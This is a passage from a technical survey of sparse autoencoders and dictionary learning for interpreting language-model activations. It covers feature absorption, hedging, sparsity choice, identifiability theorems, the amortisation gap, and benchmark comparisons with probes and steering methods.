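The user of an SAE has to choose its width, sparsity level and training data. A wider SAE can represent more features, but it may also divide one feature among several units, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured this in *A is for Absorption* with a task whose answers are known, naming the first letter of a word. An SAE with about 16,000 units for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B had one unit for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with an uppercase "L". A probe that used both units detected the letter clearly better than a probe that used one. Feature splitting does little harm if an analyst can find all the parts, and the finer division may even be useful.

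Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for layer 3, Chanin and colleagues found a unit that seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it was inactive on the word "short", where a unit specific to that word was active instead. The "short" unit's writing direction contained a component of the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as the main unit's. Because the "short" unit was about five times as active, it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting it to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other unit. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the unit's direction.

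Training leads to absorption because absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions p and q, each with a coefficient of 1. The true code for "short" needs two active units, whose coefficients sum to 2. If one unit instead writes along p + q, it can rebuild the activation alone with a coefficient of 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty is lower. The same thing happened in the earlier example of Monday and weekdays, where looking for the sparsest profiles turned "weekday" into "weekday other than Monday".

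Absorption doesn't require superposition. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four units on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could be active only if a second was also active, the SAE absorbed the second, more general feature into the first. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases where the main unit is completely inactive and a single other unit clearly takes its place.

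### Too narrow: merged features

Making the SAE narrower creates the opposite problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. An SAE with too few units can lower its reconstruction error by mixing correlated features into one direction.

The simplest case has a single unit and two perpendicular features. The general feature is active on 25% of inputs, and the specific one on a fifth of those. If the unit reads and writes along the same vector w of length 1, with no biases, it reconstructs an activation a as (w·a)w. The best w is then SVD's first direction, which contains 0.24 times as much of the specific feature as of the general one. The SAE that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained on such data learned a similar mix, with a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because mixing in the specific feature didn't make the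 unit more active. When the features were negatively correlated, the unit mixed in a negative amount of the second feature.

To measure hedging in a language model, the researchers added 64 units to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old units' directions had included parts of missing features, those directions should change along the directions of the new units. The researchers subtracted the change expected along random directions, and trained an unextended copy on the same data for comparison. They tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 units on Gemma 2 2B. Hedging was far greater in those with 4,096 units or fewer, but it was above zero in every SAE. When they added one unit to an SAE with 8,192, the new unit learned to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The old unit that lost the most of the new unit's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets and other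 files.

An SAE for a language model can suffer from both hedging and absorption, because it almost certainly has fewer units than there are features, yet has separate units for some general concepts and their special cases. Matryoshka SAEs try to prevent absorption by requiring nested groups of units, such as the first 128 and the first 512, to each reconstruct the activation on their own. This forces the early units to stay general, but they also form a very narrow SAE, which increases hedging. Giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss improved several benchmark scores. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, the right weight made the two errors nearly cancel, but a single weight can't do this for every set of features.

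### The wrong sparsity level

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that an SAE learns the wrong features when its sparsity level is wrong. The sparsity level is therefore not a free choice, though researchers often treat it as one when they compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity. The experiment used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, whose activity was correlated, with an average of 11 active at once. An SAE that allowed an average of 11 active units learned the features exactly. An SAE limited to an average of 5 mixed correlated features in every unit and had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the true directions and the same limit had a higher error, 4.88, so choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the true dictionary.

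A small example shows why an SAE can reduce its error by mixing features. Suppose two perpendicular features have coefficient 1 when active, and that they are active together on 30% of inputs and each alone on 10%. If the SAE can use only one unit per input, the true directions leave an average squared error of 0.30, because they miss one feature whenever both are present. Turning each direction 10 degrees towards the other reduces the error to 0.20. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when an SAE is allowed fewer active units than there are active features, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

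Allowing too many active units also produced mixed features, but with a limit of 18, many units were still correct. An SAE whose limit gradually fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, while one whose limit rose from 2 to 11 never fully recovered. When the right limit is unknown, it seems better to start too high than too low.

For a real model, no one knows the right number of active units. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest computing the average absolute cosine between pairs of writing directions, since mixing the same features into many units makes their directions more alike. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true number of active units. In SAEs of width 32,768 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active units. Sparse probing also worked best at roughly that number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active units.

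The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. For one layer of Gemma, the curve was almost flat over a wide range, so it ruled out very low levels but did not identify the best one. In the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest units when about 25 to 50 were active in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second. The right level may also differ between units. With 750 active, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the level was too high for some units and too low for others.

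The remaining choice is the training data, where both quantity and variety matter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 500 million or a billion tokens for each of their SAEs on Gemma and Llama, and the small SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained on 200 sentences were unstable. An SAE mixes features according to how they correlate in its training data, so a narrow dataset, in which many concepts appear together, will probably make the mixing worse.

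### When the data determine an overcomplete dictionary

All these failures come from a particular way of learning the dictionary. A separate question is whether the data determine the dictionary at all when n exceeds d. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that they can. Suppose there is no noise, every code has at most k active features, and k is less than half the spark of F. Now suppose that another dictionary B, also with n directions, rebuilds the same activations from codes b_i that have at most k active features:

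$$a_i = Fc_i = Bb_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

If the data contain enough different codes, then

$$F = BPD \qquad \text{and} \qquad b_i = PDc_i$$

where P reorders the features and D rescales them. So any algorithm that reconstructs such data exactly with k active features has found the true dictionary, however it did so. The theorem requires nothing of B except its size.

The proof is short for k = 1. If there is one activation for each feature, each activation must lie along one of B's directions, and two features can't share a direction because they aren't parallel. So B's n directions are the n features. For larger k, the activations that have the same k active features span a k-dimensional subspace. With enough activations in each subspace, B must have k directions that span it too. Hillar and Sommer then show that if the subspaces match for every possible set of k features, the individual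 directions match too.

This argument needs data for every possible set of k features. If the coefficients are random, k + 1 activations for each set are enough:

$$N = (k+1)\binom{n}{k}$$

For n = 2,000 and k = 3, this is about 5.3 billion activations. For n = 100,000 and k = 20, it is nearly 10^83, and most of those combinations would never occur in text. That many activations are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the argument to noisy data, to some dictionaries that fail the spark condition, and to data with far fewer combinations.

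Uniqueness doesn't tell anyone how to find the dictionary. Gribonval and colleagues study the objective that practical algorithms minimise, and allow for noise and a limited share of outliers. They prove that, with high probability, the objective has a local minimum close to the true dictionary if

$$\mu_1(k) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

where μ₁ is the Babel function from the previous section. The theorem also requires n to be at most of order d², and N to be at least of order d·n³. The distance from the true dictionary shrinks to zero as the noise and the penalty λ do. Unlike ICA, the theorem doesn't assume that the coefficients are independent.

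The overlap condition is strict. For 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, it allows only two or three active features, and no arrangement of that many directions could allow more than 16. The guarantee is also local, so there may be other minima far from the true dictionary, like the one where the alternating algorithm got stuck. The theorem doesn't show that any algorithm will reach the right minimum. It is consistent with the finding that SAEs move away from the true dictionary, because that result assumes a hard limit on active units below the true number, while here the solver can use as many features as necessary.

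### What the theory says about sparse autoencoders

An SAE's encoder may also be unable to compute the right code even when the SAE's directions are correct. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an SAE that has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same directions for reading and writing. They assume that overlapping features form regular patterns, such as opposite pairs or polygons, as in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues. Under these assumptions, the true directions minimise the SAE's loss, but the codes can still be wrong.

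In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features share two dimensions. The first has an axis to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. With true coefficients of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it greatly underestimates the second feature, which is the strongest, and misses the third. Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers the true coefficients when features become so rare that almost every activation contains at most one, which effectively means k = 1. They also propose a weighted loss that gives less weight to dimensions where more features overlap.

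The failure in this example is partly a limit of the activation itself, which depends on the second and third coefficients only through their difference, so no decoder could recover both. The analysis also omits the biases and activity limits that real SAEs use to suppress interference. The example therefore supports the claim that correct directions don't guarantee correct codes better than it supports the claim that SAEs work only for k = 1.

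*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* has a more positive result. It assumes that the activations contain no noise, that coefficients are non-negative, and that each activation has at most a fixed number s of active features, so k ≤ s. The total number of features can exceed d and grow as any fixed power of d. The training algorithm, called bias adaptation, adjusts each unit's bias directly instead of using a sparsity penalty. It lowers the bias if the unit is active too often and raises it if the unit is hardly ever active.

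A rarely active unit learns only from the activations that lie furthest along its direction. If one feature is slightly more common among those activations than elsewhere, the update turns the unit towards that feature, which makes the feature even more common among the activations the unit learns from next. The paper proves that this process recovers every feature under certain conditions, including that the SAE is wide enough for some unit to start sufficiently close to each feature. This appears to be the first such proof for an SAE training algorithm.

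A practical version, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the units into groups with different target frequencies, because some real features are more common than others. The paper reports that on Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method reconstructed activations as well as TopK at the same sparsity and gave more consistent features across runs. These results can't confirm that the theorem's conditions hold in a language model, because there are no known features to compare against.

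*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* asks only whether two training runs agree. It first proves that they can disagree about the codes even if they share a dictionary. In the running example, the activation (0, 1.6) already has two equally sparse codes. The paper then proves that two SAEs must have nearly the same directions and codes, up to order and sign, under four conditions:

- Every code has the same fixed number k of active units.
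- The reconstruction error is small on essentially every activation.
- The dictionary nearly preserves the lengths of codes built from the active units of any two activations in the data. This is the restricted isometry property, but only for combinations that occur.
- The active units occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.

The paper proposes three changes to a TopK SAE that should help meet these conditions. First, the SAE keeps the K coefficients with the largest absolute values, so coefficients can be negative. Second, training adds a penalty for overlap between units that are likely to be confused with one another. Third, five rounds of correction, similar to ISTA, replace the single-pass encoder. The results below are for activations of length 1, with the changes added one at a time. Agreement is the average cosine between matched directions from two runs.

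| SAE | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: agreement | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.166 | 0.81 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.177 | 0.87 |
| With the overlap penalty too | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.179 | 0.86 |
| With the five-round encoder too | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.80 |

On synthetic data with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, the changes together solved the problem almost perfectly. However, half of the synthetic coefficients were negative, which put the ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the five-round encoder gave the lowest error but also the lowest agreement. The paper suggests that the remaining obstacle is optimisation. Another possibility is that the theorem doesn't apply, because even the best SAE failed to reconstruct about 15% of the squared length.

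These results make very different assumptions about k:

| Result | Assumption about k | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | Below half the spark | With enough varied data, any exact fit has the true features |
| Gribonval and colleagues | No feature's total overlap with k others exceeds 1/4 | A local minimum near the true dictionary |
| Cui and colleagues | Effectively 1 | The best SAE returns the true coefficients |
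| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | At most a fixed number s | One training algorithm finds every feature |
| *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* | The same for every code | Two accurate SAEs nearly agree |

### Building a dictionary from stored activations

Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA), which the previous section introduced as a source of known directions, learns its dictionary without gradient descent, in a single pass over the data. It starts with a few common activations and adds each activation that matching pursuit reconstructs with a squared error above a threshold τ. Matching pursuit takes the same number of steps for every activation. The program removes duplicates, which can arise because it processes activations in batches. The user chooses τ instead of the dictionary's width. A lower τ gives a larger dictionary and better reconstructions.

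The order of the data affects the result. Suppose τ is 0.3, matching pursuit takes up to two steps, and the dictionary starts empty. If f1 and f2 arrive first, both enter the dictionary. The mixture (2.6, 0.8) then has a squared error of 0.23, so it stays out. If the mixture arrives first, its direction enters the dictionary. That direction reconstructs f1 with a squared error of only 0.09, so f1 never enters, although f2 does. Leask and colleagues suspect that the order could be very important for language models and suggest further study.

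ITDA's main advantage is that it builds a dictionary quickly. Leask and colleagues say this takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, because ITDA reached its best performance with 1.2 million tokens while the SAEs used hundreds of millions. For GPT-2 Small, they report an average of 8 minutes, against two to eight hours for an SAE, which is about 2% to 7% of the time. They also built dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, using a million activations and a consumer graphics card. The largest model with public SAEs at the time had 27 billion parameters. However, an ITDA dictionary is slower to use than an SAE, because matching pursuit is slower than an encoder.

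The drawback is usually a worse reconstruction. Leask and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with their reconstructions and measured how much of its ability to predict text the model kept. On two small Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. They don't recommend ITDA where good SAEs already exist, and think it is mainly useful for very large models or studies that need many dictionaries.

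The automatic labels can also mislead. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one direction came from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help, but it responded most strongly to text about helping students. An analyst couldn't have worked that out from the word alone.

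## Direct methods and sparse autoencoders on the same tasks

An SAE can return a wrong code because its directions are wrong or because its encoder computes the wrong coefficients for them. Direct methods help distinguish these two faults. An analyst can run a solver on the SAE's own dictionary or use the solver to learn a new dictionary from the same activations.

### The amortisation gap

A trained encoder computes a code in one pass, but a solver might find a better code for the same activation in the same dictionary. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the two. If the lasso objective measures quality, the gap for an activation a is

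$$J(\hat c) - \min_c J(c), \qquad J(c) = \tfrac12\|a - Fc\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |c_j|$$

where ĉ is the encoder's code. Suppose an encoder for f1, f2 and f3 takes the dot product of the activation with each feature and sets negative results to zero. For (2.6, 0.8) it returns (2.6, 2.2, 0), and with λ = 0.1 this code has J = 1.81. The best code, (1.94, 0.94, 0), has J = 0.29, so the gap is 1.52. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap vanishes only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

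In the many-feature sparse case, an SAE's encoder is never expressive enough. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this for n greater than d when at least two features can be active at once. They also assume that each activation determines its code, so a good solver could find it. The proof supposes that a ReLU encoder without biases returns every code exactly, and derives a contradiction:

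1. On an activation equal to f_i, unit i has to return 1, so its reading direction satisfies b_i · f_i = 1.
2. On f_i + f_j, unit i has to return 1 again, so b_i · f_j = 0.
3. This holds for every pair, so the n × n matrix of dot products b_i · f_j is the identity matrix, which has rank n.
4. The reading and writing directions have only d entries each, so the rank of that matrix is at most d, which is less than n.

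The ReLU can't help, because it changes only negative readings and the readings in steps 1 and 2 are positive. Biases can't help either if coefficients vary in size, because a unit that returns 1 for f_i and 2 for 2·f_i must have a bias of zero. The same reasoning applies to TopK and JumpReLU, whose active units pass on their readings unchanged.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that one-pass encoders may do well on most codes, and that earlier work proves this for encoders that start close to the true dictionary. So the proof shows that the gap is never zero, but not how large it is.

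### Measuring the gap

O'Neill and colleagues made synthetic activations from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time. They compared a sparse autoencoder's ordinary encoder with a larger encoder that has an extra hidden layer, and with solvers that work on each activation separately.

When trained directly on the true codes, the best of the larger encoders reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the ordinary one. Its lead was slightly bigger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. With the true dictionary supplied and only the encoders trained, the larger encoder led by nearly 10%, and a solver that started from the SAE's codes did best. In the realistic case, where neither the codes nor the dictionary are known, sparse coding (dictionary learning with a solver) recovered the codes more than 10% better than any of the autoencoders.

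The solvers had an advantage over the encoders that has little to do with inference. Half of the true coefficients were negative, and the encoders couldn't return negative values if they ended in a ReLU, as in the proof. Such an encoder would have an MCC of only 0.73 even if it got every positive coefficient right and returned zero for the rest. The comparison between the two encoders is fairer because both had the same limitation.

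On a real model, the larger encoder still outperformed the ordinary SAE, but the solver no longer did. O'Neill and colleagues used each method to learn a dictionary of 16,896 features from the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens. GPT-4o described 500 random features from each dictionary, and a second copy used the descriptions to predict which examples would activate each feature. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the larger encoder and about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and the solver. They suspect that they tuned the solver poorly, and don't yet know why the larger encoder's features were so much easier to describe.

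### Familiar features in new combinations

An encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data, while a solver works from the dictionary alone. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by withholding some combinations from training. They built synthetic activations from between 50 and 10,000 features, with ten active at a time and coefficients between 0 and 1. The task was to decide whether one target feature's coefficient exceeded 0.5. The target appeared only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test. Every feature appeared in training, because inputs without the target could contain any of the others.

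The running example shows how a linear probe can fail such a test. Suppose the training inputs contain either f1 and f2 or f2 and f3. The reading direction b1 = (1, −0.75) gives c1 on the first kind of input and −1.2·c3 on the second, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every training input correctly. On a new input that contains f1 and f3, the reading is c1 − 1.2·c3. If c1 = 0.9 and c3 = 0.5, the reading is 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the probe misses the target. If both coefficients are uniform between 0 and 1, the probe is right on only 60% of the new inputs.

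A solver would also have difficulty finding the right code in this example, because three directions in a plane allow too many possible codes. The synthetic data had more dimensions. When FISTA had the true dictionary, a simple classifier trained on FISTA's codes was right on about 97% of the new combinations, whatever the number of features. The activations therefore contain enough information to solve the task. The paper is less clear about how exact the recovered codes were, giving their MCC as at least 0.95 in the results and at least 0.83 in the conclusion.

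In the harder case, FISTA uses a dictionary learned by alternating between codes and directions. With up to about 500 features, it beat a linear probe on new combinations, with an accuracy of 0.92 against 0.83. The paper's conclusion gives the limit as 1,000 features. With more features, the learned directions got worse and the method did worse than the probe. At 10,000 features, its MCC was about 0.3 on both familiar and new combinations. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

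The SAEs still scored below dictionary learning when they had more training data. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the MCC of dictionary learning with FISTA rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 with only 1,000 training activations. The MCC of the ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 activations, and that of the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

Wider layers didn't help the SAEs enough to match FISTA either. FISTA was given the true dictionary, and its MCC jumped to nearly 1 once d exceeded roughly 2k·ln(n/k), which is 46 for these 100 features. The SAEs' MCC rose with more dimensions but stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

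The larger encoder that O'Neill and colleagues recommend can also fail on new combinations of features. In a small example with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE's encoder. The SAE then recovered familiar combinations almost perfectly but got the one withheld from training completely wrong, assigning each of that combination's activations to a combination in the training data. A more flexible encoder can close the amortisation gap on its training data without learning a rule that works on other data.

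### Swapping the encoder

To find out which part of the SAE was failing, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, started either from zero or from the encoder's code. After 100 iterations both versions gave the same answer, as expected because the lasso is a convex problem. Replacing the encoder barely helped. The SAEs' own codes and both FISTA versions had MCCs of roughly 0.15 to 0.4, while FISTA with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where dictionary learning worked. Varying the solver's penalty over three orders of magnitude brought only modest gains.

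The directions themselves were wrong. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between learned and true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35. Dictionary learning with FISTA did no better at this size. The SAEs' choice of active features was correspondingly poor:

| SAE, 5,000 features | Units active (10 is correct) | Share of active units that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | About 120 | 0.9% |
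| JumpReLU | About 300 | 0.5% |
| TopK | About 10 | 3% |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the dictionary, not the encoder. Their claim about the dictionary is well supported, since no solver can find the right code when the dictionary's directions are wrong. But for the same reason, the swap can't show how much the encoder would hurt performance if the directions were right.

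The results for a TopK SAE with 100 features suggest that an encoder can be much less accurate than its dictionary allows. The dictionary was nearly correct, with an average cosine of 0.93, and a solver using it reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. Yet only about half of the units that the encoder activated were correct, and in the test with varying amounts of data, the TopK codes never got much above 0.45.

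The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs may also have been badly tuned. In the smaller tests they activated about 90% of their units when only 10% of the features were present, so they were hardly sparse. The sweep over penalties covered the solver but not SAE training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the wrong sparsity level is enough to make an SAE learn the wrong directions.

Even a flawed SAE dictionary can be a useful starting point for dictionary learning. With 100 features, starting from the TopK SAE's directions raised the MCC from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. With random starting directions, the MCC began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. At 5,000 features, neither starting point led to a good dictionary. Running time also limits dictionary learning. It took about as long as training an SAE for up to 1,000 features, but the time then rose steeply, to as much as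 6,000 seconds.

### The same comparison on real activations

Language models have no planted features, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods by sparse-probing accuracy. They learned dictionaries of 16,384 features for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and trained a logistic probe on each method's codes for eight text-classification datasets. The table gives the average accuracy over three random seeds.

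| Input to the probe | Mean accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Codes from FISTA with a learned dictionary | 95.79% | 0.06 |
| Raw activations | 95.62% | 0.04 |
| Codes from a TopK SAE | 94.63% | 0.05 |

FISTA scored higher than the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points and by 1.2 on average. It beat the raw activations by an average of only 0.17 points, or fewer than two texts in a thousand. It was ahead on six datasets and slightly behind on computer code and European Parliament proceedings. The standard errors reflect differences between seeds, and a different set of test texts could shift the scores by more than these errors.

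On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the lead over raw activations was again 0.17 points, and the SAE tied with raw activations at 92.21%. The dictionaries for this model were built from only 50,000 tokens.

The paper also overstates one result by saying that SAE codes never beat raw activations. On the news dataset AG News, SAE codes scored 94.62% and raw activations 94.55%. The difference is well within the noise, so it doesn't change the overall conclusion.

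These datasets don't withhold any combinations of concepts, so the results don't test the claim about new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public language benchmark that withholds them. The results do show that a solver is practical with 16,384 features and loses less of the information a probe needs than a TopK SAE does, but they provide little evidence about whether the directions are the model's own.

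### A solver inside the autoencoder

An SAE can also use a solver as its encoder, so that the dictionary adapts to the solver during training. In a matching-pursuit SAE, the encoder picks features one at a time, subtracting each feature's contribution before it picks the next. Training backpropagates through all of these steps to adjust the dictionary. The encoder and decoder share the same directions, so the SAE needs only about half the usual number of parameters.

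Costa and colleagues argue that one-pass encoders push SAEs towards nearly perpendicular directions, because such an encoder scores every feature at once and so counts twice whatever two overlapping features share. A sequential encoder avoids this by subtracting the first feature before it scores the second. They trained both kinds of SAE on images of handwritten digits. With ten active features, the sequential SAE, which uses matching pursuit, kept improving as they enlarged the dictionary, while the one-pass SAEs levelled off. Its directions overlapped more than theirs across the whole dictionary, but the ones it used together on any one image overlapped less. It tended to pick a prototype of the whole digit first and then add pen strokes.

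This order suits hierarchical features. A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), used synthetic data with 20 planted features. Eleven were general, and three of those each had three more specific features beneath them. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the general features into the specific ones. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels separate but made related specific features point away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both levels when the overlap between specific features was low or moderate, but it also made errors when the overlap was high.

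The companion paper also reports that the matching-pursuit SAE gives better reconstructions than one-pass SAEs at the same sparsity for four image models. The user can increase its number of active features after training, whereas a TopK SAE can get worse when it uses more units than it was trained with. On a model that handles images and captions, the usual SAEs learned mostly separate features for pictures and for text, while the matching-pursuit SAE learned more features that responded to both.

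Only the synthetic test had known features, and 20 is a small number. Barin-Pacela and colleagues add that the encoder has the same weaknesses as matching pursuit, which doesn't refit earlier coefficients and can't drop a feature chosen by mistake. They suggest a compromise called LISTA, which turns rounds of ISTA into trainable layers. LISTA updates all coefficients together and needs 10 to 20 layers to match a hundred or more rounds of FISTA.

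### When the analyst already has a concept in mind

Often an analyst wants to find or change one particular concept, and can collect examples with and without it. There is then no need to decompose the activations at all. The simplest method is difference in means, the supervised baseline in the semi-NMF steering test:

$$w = \bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-} = \sum_j (\bar c_{j+} - \bar c_{j-})\, f_j$$

where the bars are averages over the examples with (+) and without (−) the concept, and noise is left out. If the two sets of examples differ only in the average coefficient of the target feature, every other term cancels and w points along the feature's writing direction. Anything else that differs between the sets gets mixed in.

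A logistic probe instead learns to predict the label. It estimates the probability that the concept is present as

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot a + \beta)}}$$

and adjusts w and β to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The result is a reading direction. In the running example, if c1 and c2 are independent, difference in means for f1 gives (1, 0), which is f1 itself. A probe gives (0.8, −0.6), which ignores f2. Adding the probe's direction to an activation would raise c1 by 1.25 but lower c2 by 0.75. We would therefore expect probes to be good at detecting a concept but poor at steering.

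*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods against SAEs on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the labels of public SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that expressed it, and 72 ordinary responses were the negative examples. The detection test also included difficult negatives, such as texts that used a related word in another sense. The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

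| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA on the positive texts | 0.652 | 0.105 |

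The two supervised methods detected concepts equally well, but difference in means steered the model more than twice as well as the other, as we would expect from the running example. Asking the model to include the concept steered it far better than either method.

The SAEs' poor detection score was mostly a labelling problem. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to pick the best SAE feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap between SAEs and difference in means. They say that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. But choosing features this way did not improve steering, and counting words detected the concepts almost as well as the chosen SAE features.

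Better feature selection can help with steering too. *Steering LLMs?* used a supervised procedure to select and label SAE features, and came close to the benchmark's score of 0.615 for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. This procedure required labelled data. Shafran and colleagues' semi-NMF directions needed no such labels and often did as well as difference in means, but on a different and narrower test.

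### Do SAE features make better probes?

Even if no single SAE feature is the best detector, a set of interpretable features might help a probe learn from poor data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as recognising basketball players' names and judging whether a tweet is happy. They took Gemma 2 9B's activation on the last token of each text. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

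The experiment simulates a practitioner choosing among several methods. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. They chose the one that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. Then they repeated the selection with SAE probes included. If SAEs have an advantage the other methods lack, the second selection should do better on average.

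With plenty of data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also brought no meaningful improvement when there were as few as two training examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. A direct comparison with logistic regression found no benefit from SAEs when some training labels were flipped. Performance differed little across eight older and newer SAE designs, and the slight upward trend was not statistically significant.

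SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after translation into French and was not active on the French phrase. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute such failures to badly learned dictionaries. The feature could also be a genuine one that is specific to English, in which case an analyst who picked it would have the same problem even with a perfect dictionary.

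An earlier report found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce such an advantage. On 60 datasets, they gave the SAE probe each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value on the last token. The share of datasets on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when the raw-activation probe also used the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens, the SAE probe's share fell to 8.7%.

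These results are strong evidence against routinely adding current SAEs to probes, but weaker evidence about whether the SAEs found the right features. A logistic probe on raw activations can learn any reading direction, so even the true dictionary might offer little improvement, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge. ICA's good scores on a similar benchmark are also limited evidence that it found the right features.

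### Supervised dictionaries

A probe tests one concept at a time. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a whole dictionary from labels and used it as a standard for evaluating SAEs. They chose a task that GPT-2 Small can do and that earlier research had explained in detail. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe such a sentence: the name that appears twice, the name that appears once, and the order of the two names at the start.

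The dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute. This direction is the average activation over sentences with that value minus the average over all sentences. If the attributes vary independently and each adds its own contribution to the activation, this difference equals the value's contribution, apart from a constant. A sentence's activation is then approximately the overall average plus the directions for its three attribute values. To change "Mary" to another name, the analyst subtracts the direction for "Mary" and adds the direction for the other name.

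The supervised dictionary approximated the activations well enough for the model to keep doing the task, and edits made with it reliably changed the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues compared it with SAEs they had trained on either the task's sentences or ordinary web text. The SAEs learned features corresponding to the attributes, but edits made with them were less successful.

Two kinds of error also appeared during SAE training. The SAE could miss a feature that mattered to the model when another had a slightly larger magnitude, and it could split an attribute with only two values into many features that were hard to interpret. These comparisons are more informative than a benchmark score because they show what a good decomposition could achieve on the same activations. But they require a task whose relevant concepts the analyst already knows, with few enough attributes to label,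 so they provide little evidence about a layer's features on broad text.

### Concepts that no one has named yet

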